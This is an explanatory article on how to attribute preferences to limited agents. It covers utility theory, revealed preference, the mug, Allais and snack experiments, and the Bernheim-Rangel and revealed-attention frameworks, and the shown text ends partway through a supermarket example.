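# What it means for a limited agent to have preferences

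## Preferences, utility and the ways real choosers fall short

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose among options, given what they believe and want. An agent is usually a person, though economists and computer scientists apply the same theory to firms, animals and machines. Its central concept is preference, a ranking of one option above another that somebody attributes to an agent. Attributing a preference is easy when a single ranking accounts for all of an agent's choices. But people often choose differently on different occasions, even when the options are the same. What fact, then, makes it true that such a person prefers one option to the other?

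A limited agent has finite time, memory, attention or computing power, or makes inconsistent choices. Every real agent is limited in this sense, but the standard theory starts from an agent with none of these limits.

### Orderings and choices

Economists write x ≽ y when an agent either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them, and they usually assume that this relation is complete and transitive. For a diner choosing among fish, chicken and a vegetarian stew, completeness means that the diner can rank every pair of dishes, ties included. A diner who can rank fish against chicken but has no view on how the stew compares with either has incomplete preferences, which is different from being indifferent. If the stew becomes a euro cheaper, an indifferent diner will order it, but one who cannot compare the dishes may still be unable to choose. Transitivity means that if the diner ranks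 fish at least as high as chicken, and chicken at least as high as stew, then the diner ranks fish at least as high as stew. Someone who prefers fish to chicken, chicken to stew and stew to fish violates transitivity, and whichever dish they pick, there is another they prefer.

Given both assumptions (and a technical one about continuity when there are infinitely many options), an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, explains this with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes her options on it, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity ensures that none has more than one. Any numbers that increase from the bottom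 row to the top can then serve as utilities, so three rows could be numbered 3, 2, 1 or 900, 7, 0.5 from the top down. These numbers show only how the options rank and don't measure anything else, such as pleasure.

Completeness is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls it "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". A person comparing two jobs on salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for these criteria, and that does not seem to be a mistake.

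Nobody can look at Jill's sheet of paper, so economists infer preferences from choices. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the basic test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, in 1938. It requires that if an agent picks x from a set of options (a menu) that also contains y, the agent never picks y from a menu that also contains x. Collins's *Rationality* describes a case that violates the axiom. A diner picks fish over chicken, hears from the waiter that there is also a vegetarian dish, and switches to chicken. The diner has chosen each dish when the other was available, and no single strict ranking of the dishes can produce this choice reversal.

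Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2022), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, call a version of this axiom a "minimal" condition, and some odd choosers do satisfy it. Suppose an observer sees the circular diner choose only from pairs, taking fish over chicken, chicken over stew, and stew over fish. No pair comes up twice, so the weak axiom holds. The diner violates it only when offered all three dishes at once, because every possible choice then contradicts an earlier one. Observers rarely see every menu, so they need a strong axiom that forbids such cycles directly, as Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) explain in *Supplement to Preferences*. *Transitivity of preferences* reports that the economist Sydney Afriat made this a practical test in 1967 by showing that some utility function fits a finite record of purchases exactly when the record satisfies a close relative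 of the strong axiom that allows for ties.

Describing the options more finely can make any agent's choices look consistent. If "fish" is split into "fish when the alternative is chicken" and "fish when the alternative is stew", the circle disappears. To block this, the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The remedy works, but someone must judge which differences meet that standard before calling the choices consistent or inconsistent, and that judgment can't be made from the choices alone.

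### What the representation theorems prove

Most choices involve risk, and two famous theorems extend the account to them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, considered prospects: lists of outcomes, each with a known probability. They assumed an ordering that is complete and transitive, and added two conditions. Continuity means, roughly, that if Q ranks between P and R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q. Independence means that if P is at least as good as Q, then mixing each of them with the same third prospect R, in the same proportions, leaves the order unchanged. For any agent who meets these conditions there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks prospects by their expected utility,

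V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. In his set-up, an agent chooses an act, the world is in one of several states, and the act and the state together determine the outcome. Johanna Thoma gives the example of choosing whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Staying in town leads to life as usual in either state, while moving to the boat leads to life afloat with or without storm damage, depending on the state. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, there is a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

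An agent whose preferences are consistent in these ways can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it does not follow that the agent has a utility function inside it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, rational agents "merely act as if they maximize" expected utility and need not have the concept. For example, a machine could hold a ranked list of gambles and always take the higher of any two. If the ranking obeys the axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's result supplies a utility function for the machine, even though the machine never calculates expected utility. Some philosophers have still hoped to use the theorems as definitions, so that having certain beliefs and utilities is just having preferences that the numbers represent. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that the beliefs and utilities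 so defined are either inaccurate or uninteresting.

Both theorems assume that an agent's preferences already satisfy the axioms, which is the more serious problem when the agent is limited. Preferences that violate the axioms have no expected-utility representation from which to infer anything.

### Inconsistent choices

The best-known violations come from experiments that keep the options fixed and change the frame. A frame is a feature of the situation that affects the choice but isn't part of the options, such as a default or the order of presentation. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into sellers, choosers and buyers. They gave each seller a coffee mug and asked whether the seller would give it up at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. They gave the choosers nothing and asked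 whether they would rather have a mug or the money at each price. Buyers said whether they would pay each price for a mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

Sellers and choosers faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with a sum of money, yet at $5 the typical seller kept the mug and the typical chooser took the cash. Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain the difference. In markets run under the same rules, students made 91 percent of the trades that theory predicted for tokens with a fixed cash value, but 31 percent for mugs, pens and other goods.

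No student valued the mug both ways, so the reversal was observed only between groups, and one has to infer what each person would have done in the other frame. A related experiment by Jack Knetsch, described in the same paper, allows a rough estimate. In a class given mugs, 89 percent chose to keep them rather than swap for a chocolate bar. In a class given chocolate bars, only 10 percent chose a mug. If the classes were otherwise alike, at least 79 percent of students would have kept whichever object they were given.

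Kahneman and colleagues took the mug result to be a real effect of ownership on preferences rather than a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, are less comfortable with it, because being handed a mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much. But they point out that this leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

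The French economist Maurice Allais found a different kind of inconsistency, one that involves independence. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) gives the original questions. The first is a choice between A, 100 million francs for certain, and B, which pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between C, 100 million with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing, and D, 500 million with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing. Many people choose A and then D. It is easiest to see what is wrong with that by imagining a lottery with a hundred tickets (prizes in millions of francs):

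| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each question the last column is the same for both options, so it cannot favour either. Without that column, the two questions are identical. Choosing A over B requires 0.11u(100) to be greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and choosing D over C requires it to be smaller. A consistent person may therefore choose A and C, or B and D, and expected utility theory does not rank one pair above the other. Yet some people choose A and D. Savage made the same kind of inconsistent choice when Allais put two such questions to him over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, and his answers violated one of his own axioms.

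### Limited computation

A chess player can fall short without contradicting herself. She may want to win but overlook a forced mate, a sequence that ends in checkmate whatever the opponent replies, and play a move that lets the opponent escape with a draw. If we treated her move as revealing her preference, we would conclude that she prefers a draw to a win, even though she wants to win. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that choice depends on belief as well as preference, so someone who is wrong about what is available can choose y while preferring x. If she overlooked the same kind of mate in every game, her choices would be perfectly consistent, but she would still be failing to get what she wants.

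Even experienced chess players sometimes miss a forced win. *Complexity and Choice* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) uses data on about 227 million moves by experienced players on the website Lichess. It considers only endgames with six or fewer pieces, which computers have solved completely, and only positions where the player had at least one move that forced a win and at least one that did not. Players gave up the win about 6 percent of the time, partly out of haste, since most of the games were speed chess. Adding two steps to the mate that followed from a winning move cut the rate at which players chose it by between 10 and 24 percent. This suggests that players missed wins because they could not see far enough ahead, since a player who secretly wanted a draw would have no reason to care how long the mate was.

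Thinking harder cannot always remove inconsistency, because full consistency requires more computation than any possible thinker could do. Savage worried that a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar point about beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports his calculation that 140 independent beliefs yield about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to check for contradictions, which would take a very fast supercomputer some 20 billion years.

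Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, built a research programme on these limits and called it bounded rationality. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that economists assume people have a stable, complete ranking of options and unlimited skill in calculation. He found no evidence that anyone performs the required computations when a choice is at all complex. He estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, and that a sensible search would examine fewer than a hundred. He proposed instead a chooser who sets a level that counts as good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

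Preferences are harder to infer from behaviour when people choose as Simon describes, by accepting an option that is good enough. If a man who will sell his house for anything above $15,000 accepts an offer of $16,000, this doesn't show that he prefers $16,000 to $25,000, because he may never have received the larger offer. An observer must know how he searched for offers to infer his preferences from the sale.

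In all these cases, it is important to separate the descriptive question of what the agent prefers from the normative question of what it should choose. The AI researcher Paul Christiano treats the descriptive question as a problem of goal inference. We can describe the chess player as wanting to win, but concluding that she ought to have played the mating move also requires a standard for judging her. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry draws the same distinction between the fact that small children cannot run a mile in four minutes and the assessment that they are not excellent runners.

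Descriptive and normative questions about choice are easy to confuse because economists use the same axioms to model what people do and to judge whether it is rational. Some researchers have also linked the two deliberately. Mongin (2017) describes how, in the 1970s, a few experimenters inspired by Allais asked subjects for the reasons behind their choices and used the answers to draw conclusions about what is rational. The question here is descriptive. There is disagreement about whether anyone can answer it without also taking a position on the normative question, and some of the views below depend on that.

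### The apple and the chocolate bar

One more experiment is simple enough to serve as a test case for every view. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, insurance companies, a hospital and several shops. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later at a stated time of day. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and a nut snack. The experimenters returned at the promised time and asked what the person would like right now, without mentioning the earlier choice. Many people felt they ought to stick to it, and the experimenters told them they could have anything.

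The study covered 200 employees in four groups of 50. The groups differed in whether people were likely to be hungry (late afternoon) or not (just after lunch) when they made each of the two choices.

| First choice made when | Snack due when | Chose healthy in advance | Of those, switched to unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 56% | 69% |
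| Not hungry | Not hungry | 74% | 62% |

Of the 99 people who chose a healthy snack in advance, about 70 took an unhealthy one on the day. Only about five switched from unhealthy to healthy. If people were merely fickle, the numbers switching in each direction would have been closer.

Hunger affected the choices. Among people due to get their snack in a week, late in the afternoon, those who chose while hungry were half as likely to pick fruit as those who had just had lunch. But hunger doesn't explain all the switching, because most of the fruit-choosers in the last group also switched, and they were not hungry on either occasion. Read and van Leeuwen attributed this to the extra weight people give to immediate rewards, which economists model as hyperbolic discounting. They did not think the workers were ignorant of their own tastes, and compared them to smokers who promise to quit after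 one last cigarette but are quite aware of wanting cigarettes.

If a worker picks an apple for next week but a chocolate bar when the day comes, it is unclear which one the worker prefers. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry notes that the axioms apply to preferences at a single moment and that people change their minds, so the worker need not be inconsistent in the strict sense. But this explanation fits less well when the change is so lopsided that an observer could have predicted it a week ahead, and it doesn't help anyone decide which snack to bring next time. Discussing the study's hunger effect, Infante and colleagues make the same complaint as with the mugs, that even if the pattern looks irrational, nothing in it shows whether the apple or the Mars bar is the rational choice.

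Seven views give different accounts of what would make an answer true:

1. Preferences are the consistent part of choice: one option ranks above another only where the agent's choices do not conflict.
2. Preferences are hidden aims, which the agent has all along and which mistakes keep from showing in some choices.
3. Preferences are the aims that best explain the behaviour once an observer has written down an explicit model of the agent's errors.
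4. Preferences are the aims that the agent's limited thinking serves efficiently, given what time, memory and computation cost.
5. Preferences are whatever the best overall interpretation of the agent assigns to it, making sense of its beliefs, desires and actions together.
6. There is no single stable ordering to find, because people construct their preferences as they choose or are divided among several.
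7. Preferences are what the agent would endorse after reflecting, with better information and time to think.

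## Preferences as the consistent part of choice

The simplest answer is that preferences summarise an agent's choices and describe nothing behind them. Saying that a diner prefers fish to chicken means that the diner picks fish when both are available. The economist Douglas Bernheim (2008) defends this view in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* and traces it to the beginnings of revealed preference theory. On this view, utility functions are useful only for organising what we know about behaviour and predicting choices that nobody has observed.

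Bernheim avoids looking behind choices mainly because too many stories about hidden aims fit the same behaviour. He imagines a man who must either split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. The man always splits it, because he would feel guilty otherwise, but he would be happier still if someone else decided to give him the whole prize. Letting him choose between deciding for himself and having the whole prize imposed on him might not reveal this, because he would be responsible for the imposition and might refuse it out of guilt. There may also be no aims to discover, since someone who chooses by working through a checklist can behave quite systematically without pursuing any underlying objective.

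If preferences are just choices, we need a way to handle choices that conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose keeping whatever is consistent in an agent's choices and leaving the rest undecided. They offer this as a standard for judging welfare and take no position on whether people have true utility functions. But one can also read it as the descriptive claim that an agent prefers one option to another exactly when it consistently chooses the first over the second.

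### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel define a choice situation as a menu and a frame, which they call an ancillary condition. The data are what the agent picks, or would pick, in every situation. They call x unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the agent never picks y from a menu that contains x, whatever the frame. The agent need not always pick x, since it may pick a third option instead.

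Suppose a diner likes fish and chicken, and tends to order whichever comes first on the menu. The diner orders stew only when there is nothing else. The restaurant has two versions of its menu.

| Dishes available | Frame 1: fish printed first | Frame 2: chicken printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, chicken | Fish | Chicken |
| Fish, chicken, stew | Fish | Chicken |
| Fish, stew | Fish | Fish |
| Chicken, stew | Chicken | Chicken |

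The diner never orders stew when fish or chicken is available, so both rank above stew. Fish and chicken are unranked because the diner sometimes orders fish when chicken is available and sometimes orders chicken when fish is available. Testing these choices against the weak axiom of revealed preference would show only that the diner is inconsistent, whereas P* keeps two of the three comparisons. The diner need not be indifferent between fish and chicken, since a small discount on one might not change what the diner orders.

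P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose fish ranked above chicken, chicken above stew, and stew above fish, and all three were on the menu. The diner could not order chicken, because fish is available. Likewise, chicken rules out stew, and stew rules out fish. The diner would have to order nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that the agent picks something from every menu (if leaving hungry is possible, it counts as an option). The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

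The proof depends on knowing what the agent would pick from the larger menu. The circular diner of the previous section took fish over chicken, chicken over stew and stew over fish, and if we know only these three choices, P* has a cycle. Once we learn that this diner orders fish when all three dishes are available, stew no longer ranks above fish and the cycle disappears. Fish still ranks above chicken and chicken above stew, but fish and stew are unranked, so P* need not be transitive. As long as P* has no cycles, though, every finite menu contains at least one option with nothing ranked above it.

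P* is also the most discriminating criterion that never overrules the agent's choices. A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks some available option above the one the agent picked. P* never does this, because it ranks x above y only if the agent never picks y when x is available. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, the agent must have picked y in some situation where x was available, and that criterion overrules the choice. Any criterion that never overrules a choice can therefore rank only pairs that P* already ranks.

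A drawback of respecting every choice is that an option can be unbeaten on a menu from which the agent never picks it. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that buying nothing is best for this shopper on the large menu, because the shopper chose it there. One could also argue for strawberry, which the shopper chose over every other flavour, and over buying nothing, when the decision was easier. Under P*, both options are acceptable.

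Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein independently developed much the same framework. In *(A, f)* (2008), they describe behaviour by a function that assigns a chosen option to each pair of a menu A and a frame f. The frame might be a default, the order of a list, or a picture of a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. Their relation ranks x above y if the agent picks x from {x, y} in every frame. It takes less data to apply than P*, but choices from pairs can cycle, so Salant and Rubinstein need further conditions. For their main results, they assume that the agent follows a single ordering within each frame.

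### The best-fitting complete ordering

Someone who wants an answer for fish and chicken could instead look for the complete ordering that comes closest to the diner's choices. This is the approach of Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*. Take any candidate ordering and any observed choice, and count the options on the menu that the ordering places above the one the agent picked. Each of them would have to change places with the chosen option before the choice agreed with the ordering, so each counts as one swap. The swaps index weights these counts by how often each observation occurs and finds the ordering with the lowest total:

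I(f) = min over P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the agent faced menu A and picked a. The minimum measures how inconsistent the agent is, and the ordering that achieves it is the agent's "swaps preference".

Suppose an observer sees the diner once in each of the eight situations in the table. The ordering fish, chicken, stew fits every choice in frame 1 but needs 2 swaps in frame 2, one when the diner orders chicken over fish and one when the diner orders chicken from all three. The ordering chicken, fish, stew also needs 2 swaps in total, and every other ordering needs at least 5. So the index ranks stew last and leaves fish and chicken tied. But if the observer sees frame 1, the fish-first printing, three times as often, the ordering with fish on top still needs 2 swaps while the one with chicken on top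 needs 6. The diner now counts as preferring fish, only because the restaurant printed more of the fish-first menus.

Apesteguia and Ballester give a good reason for counting frequencies in some settings. They suppose that the agent has a true ordering and departs from it by mistake. If, for any two options, the agent picks the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both, the index identifies the true ordering. They prove that several standard models of error meet this condition, including models in which the agent slips at random and models in which random noise affects its valuations. Models in which the agent fails to notice some options can violate it. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shoppers with ordinary budgets and find that only some models of interest satisfy the condition they need.

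However, the printing always pushes the diner's choices in a known direction, so they are not random slips. A proof that assumes a true ordering behind the choices also conflicts with the idea that there is nothing to preference beyond choice. Without assuming such an ordering, it is hard to see why the more common frame should determine what the diner prefers.

The swaps index can even contradict P*. Suppose an observer records twenty choices. Nine times the agent takes x over y, nine times y over z, once z over x, and once y from all three. The ordering x, y, z needs only 2 swaps and every other ordering needs at least 9, so the swaps preference puts x above z. But the agent never picked x when z was available, so z P* x. The two methods disagree because P* compares x and z only on menus that contain both, whereas the index also uses the eighteen choices that connect them through y. Those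 eighteen choices are informative if choices are treated as noisy evidence about an ordering, but if preferences are nothing more than the agent's choices, it is strange to say that the agent prefers x to z when it has never chosen x with z available.

Economists have several older measures of inconsistency, most of them designed for shoppers with budgets. Afriat's index is the smallest share of income that must be removed from every budget to make the violations disappear, and Hal Varian's version allows a different share for each budget. Houtman and Maks count the fewest observations that must be removed to make the rest consistent. The money pump index adds up the money a trader could extract from the agent by exploiting its cycles. Unlike these measures, the swaps index measures how bad a choice is by the number of better options the agent passed over, so picking the worst of ten options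 counts nine times as much as picking the second best.

The choice of measure affects how real people are ranked. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy of them were perfectly consistent. Among the other 58, the swaps index ranked people almost exactly as Houtman and Maks's count does (a rank correlation of 0.97) but agreed much less with Afriat's index (0.51). Even the first two measures sometimes disagree. Dropping two of one participant's choices makes the rest consistent, but those two account for 5 swaps. Another participant needs three choices dropped, at one swap each. The first participant is therefore less rational by the swaps index but more rational by Houtman and Maks's count.

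### What the choices leave open

P* avoids the problem of frequencies, but an observer still has to decide what counts as an option and what counts as a frame. Describing the options finely enough would remove every conflict between the agent's choices, which is the problem Broome's proposal was meant to solve. Bernheim and Rangel instead suggest imagining that somebody else chooses for the agent. A red car would still be red, so colour belongs to the option, but it would no longer be true that the agent chose the car on a Tuesday, so that belongs to the frame.

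The test gives clear answers in many cases, but not all. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, because it is part of what the agent will experience. Salant and Rubinstein treat moods as frames. Their example is someone who picks the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. This person has no unambiguous preferences if moods are frames, but has a complete ordering for each mood, with no conflict between them, if moods are part of the options. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts may draw the line in different places, and reply that their framework at least shows where those analysts disagree. That may be enough for debating a policy, but it makes what someone prefers depend on where the analyst draws the line, which the person's choices don't settle.

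A similar problem arises over which choices to count. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set some choices aside, chiefly when the agent seems to have misperceived the menu. Suppose somebody chooses x when a person describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we then learn that the room was dark, we should go by the choice of x, because the agent may have been unable to read the writing. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and we don't infer that they want to be hit. Even without hard evidence of misperception, an analyst may provisionally treat such situations as suspect and check how much the conclusions depend on leaving them out. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in sound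 ones. The agent misunderstands the menu but chooses correctly given that understanding.

They are more cautious about other grounds for discarding choices. Asking the agent which of two conflicting choices should stand only produces another choice, made in its own frame and open to the same question. The more common choice shouldn't win automatically either, because one can multiply frames at will, which leaves no neutral way to count them, and because the agent may understand the options best in a rare frame. Both points are also objections to the swaps index. Keeping only the choices that fit together can work in particular cases, but it is hard to turn into a general rule, because any behaviour is coherent if one looks at a small enough part of it.

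An essay on the LSE blog supports this caution. Desires for health or good taste are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. Economists should presume that none of a person's conflicting choices is a mistake unless there are specific grounds for calling one a mistake, such as a false belief. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, criticize the choice-based framework for lacking a clear theory of error, and argue that theorists who infer welfare from conflicting choices must state the values they rely on. The pedestrian is easy to classify, but it is harder to say whether someone who drinks alcohol despite the medical evidence is making a mistake.

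Consistent errors are a more serious problem, because P* can reveal an error only when choices conflict. The chess player who overlooks the same kind of mate in every game never picks the winning move, so P* ranks the drawing move above it. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that an analyst should set those choices aside because she did not see all her options. In extreme cases such as dementia, where nearly every choice is suspect, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is sound. Both repairs are sensible, but they use evidence or judgement about what the agent noticed or understood to decide which choices count, so preferences are no longer a summary of choices alone.

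How much P* leaves unranked depends on how strongly frames affect the agent. A student in the mug experiment might behave like the median seller if given a mug and like the median chooser if not. Under P*, this student prefers the mug to any sum below $3.12, prefers any sum above $7.12 to the mug, and has no preference between the mug and the amounts in between. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such gaps close as the effect of the frame shrinks, and that in the limit P* agrees with the standard theory.

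But small inconsistencies can also add up. Economists often model impatience by supposing that people count today's enjoyment in full and multiply all later enjoyment by some fraction β, in addition to a steady discount for each day of delay. Bernheim and Rangel work out P* for such a person, treating the order and timing of decisions as the frame. One plan ranks above another only if it still comes out ahead when its later rewards are multiplied by β once for every day of delay and the other plan's are multiplied by β just once. Suppose two plans each give a single reward thirty days from now, and β is 0.95, a slight bias towards the present. P* then ranks the plan with the better reward higher only if that reward is worth at least about 4.4 times as much as the other. This is because someone could break the decision into daily steps with temptations along the way, and a person who foresaw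 giving in to one might settle for the smaller reward. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases their criterion may help with short bouts of procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

They can recover a good deal by ignoring decisions made in stages and keeping only those the person makes all at once. For ordinary budgets, the best plan is then the one the person would commit to at the start. But this relies on the kind of coherence argument they call hard to make precise.

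Salant and Rubinstein give a more extreme example, in which a consumer multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements for it and buys the one with the highest score. Enough advertising will sell this consumer anything, so no product ranks above any other. Yet the consumer follows a simple rule with one fixed value for each product, and an observer who knew the rule could predict every purchase. Salant and Rubinstein conclude that how an agent responds to frames carries information that is lost if we look only at which options it picks in some frame or other. The fixed values are plausible candidates for the consumer's preferences, but calling them preferences relies on a claim about how the consumer makes choices, as well as on the choices themselves.

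### The snack

The worker who picked an apple a week ahead and took a Mars bar on the day was choosing a snack to eat at the same hour, and with the same appetite, both times. Only the time of choosing differed, and Bernheim and Rangel count that as part of the frame. They note that some people would trust the advance choice because it is free from temptation, while others would trust the choice on the day because only then does the worker fully appreciate the reward. The two choices don't show which view is right. Asking the worker beforehand which choice should count wouldn't help either, because the answer would be another choice made in advance.

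The worker therefore prefers neither the apple to the Mars bar nor the Mars bar to the apple. About 75 of the 200 employees switched between healthy and unhealthy snacks and are in the same position. The other 125 or so chose the same kind of snack both times. As far as two choices can show, the worker who switched still prefers both the apple and the Mars bar to the crisps, which were available both times but which the worker never chose.

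## Preferences as hidden aims that mistakes distort

In some retail energy markets, competing suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. If a household always chooses the more expensive of two tariffs, P* ranks that one higher, because the household's choices never conflict. It is much more plausible that the household wants to pay less and miscalculated. Even Infante and colleagues, who generally reject this way of thinking, accept it for energy bills.

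Many behavioural economists extend the idea to choice in general. They hold that people have latent preferences that their choices can fail to reveal because of mistakes. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the approach in their book *Nudge*. They describe a bad decision as one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Read as a definition of preference, this means that an agent prefers x to y if it would choose x over y under those four conditions. The definition fits the chess player who overlooks a forced mate. She would play the mating move if she could see further ahead, so she prefers to win, however often she blunders. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for the attempt to work out such preferences from actual choices.

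### Choices and a theory of mistakes

Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that choices never reveal preferences without further assumptions, even in standard economics. This is their reply to the worry that any behaviour can express any preference once we allow for mistakes. Their extreme example is a woman who takes cake whenever she can choose between cake and a painful death. She might still be happiest if somebody imposed the painful death on her, but her choices could not reveal this, as with Bernheim's man who always splits the prize. Nobody believes this story, but we need an assumption to rule it out because her behaviour can't. Köszegi and Rabin therefore think it is legitimate to replace the assumption that people always choose correctly with other reasonable ones.

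Their method has three steps. First, the economist makes a minimal assumption about preferences, usually that people prefer more money to less whatever event they are betting on, and uses it to infer their beliefs from their bets. Second, the economist compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. Third, if they differ, the economist writes down a joint theory of preferences and mistakes that explains the behaviour in this setting and in as many others as possible.

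Köszegi and Rabin apply the method to two people, Giles and Fiona, who choose between bets on the next toss of a fair coin. Each bet pays h dollars on heads and t dollars on tails. Giles always picks the bet with the higher value of 0.5√h + 0.5√t. Fiona does the same if she has seen no earlier tosses, but after six heads in a row she uses 0.45√h + 0.55√t, and after six tails the weights swap. So after six heads Fiona prefers a bet paying $9 on heads and $11 on tails to one paying $11 on heads and $9.20 on tails. Giles would take the second bet, which pays more on average.

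Fiona's choices depend on tosses that have nothing to do with the next one. The natural explanation is that she commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks tails is due after a run of heads. If the odd weights express this false belief, her preferences are given by the same square-root function as Giles's and are as easy to identify as his. This explanation is also more useful for interpreting her other choices than the theory that she has no false belief and simply enjoys betting on a change. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads. We can infer that she prefers blueberries if she thinks tails is more likely, but not if she just likes certain bets.

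Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge a harder case, in which somebody has clearly made a mistake but it is unclear what the mistake was. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit to that now if she could. During labour she asks for them. She may have suffered from projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much a change in one's state will change what one wants. If so, she didn't appreciate how bad the pain would be, and her later choice shows what she prefers. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still endorsed, in which case her earlier choice shows what she prefers.

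Economists could look for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. This may work for projection bias and self-control, but it can't separate theories that predict all the same choices and disagree only about which are mistakes. Computer scientists who infer reward functions from behaviour need a model of errors for much the same reason.

### What inattentive choosers reveal

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give a precise theory of one kind of mistake, which is failing to notice an option. Their agent has a complete and transitive ordering, notices some of the options on the menu, and picks the best of those. Without some restriction on what the agent notices, this theory would be empty, since the agent might always have overlooked everything except the option it picked. Masatlioglu and colleagues add a single condition, that removing an unnoticed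 option never changes what the agent notices. If Γ(S) is the set of options the agent notices on menu S, then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

They call such a rule an attention filter. Shoppers who look only at the first page of search results follow one, and so do people who consider only the three cheapest suppliers. Someone who rationally decides which options are worth inspecting also follows one.

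Suppose a diner orders fish from a menu of fish, chicken and stew, but orders chicken when stew is not on the menu. If the diner had not noticed the stew, removing it would not have changed the order. So the diner must have noticed the stew and ordered fish anyway, which means the diner prefers fish to stew. The two choices don't show whether the diner prefers fish to chicken. The diner may like fish better and have overlooked it on the short menu, or like chicken better and have overlooked it on the long one.

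In general, if removing y from a menu changes the agent's choice from x to something else, the agent prefers x to y. Transitivity then implies further preferences. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these two steps find everything about preferences that choices reveal under their assumptions. They also prove that the theory fits an agent's choices exactly when the steps never produce a cycle, so some patterns of choice would refute the theory.

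Choice reversals are the procedure's only evidence of preference, whereas they can only remove comparisons from P*. If an agent satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference on every menu, removing an option it didn't pick never changes its choice, so an observer learns nothing about its preferences. The agent may know every option and always take its favourite, or it may notice only the one it takes.

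The two methods can even contradict each other. Suppose a supermarket stocks granola, muesli, oats and cornflakes in two aisles with room for two products each. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too large to share an aisle. Oats and cornflakes go in the first aisle whenever the supermarket has them, and granola goes there only if there is space left after everything else. One shopper likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but never goes beyond the first aisle.

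| In stock | First aisle | Shopper picks |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Oats, cornflakes | Oats |
| Granola, muesli, oats | Muesli, oats | Muesli |
| Granola, muesli | Granola, muesli | Granola |

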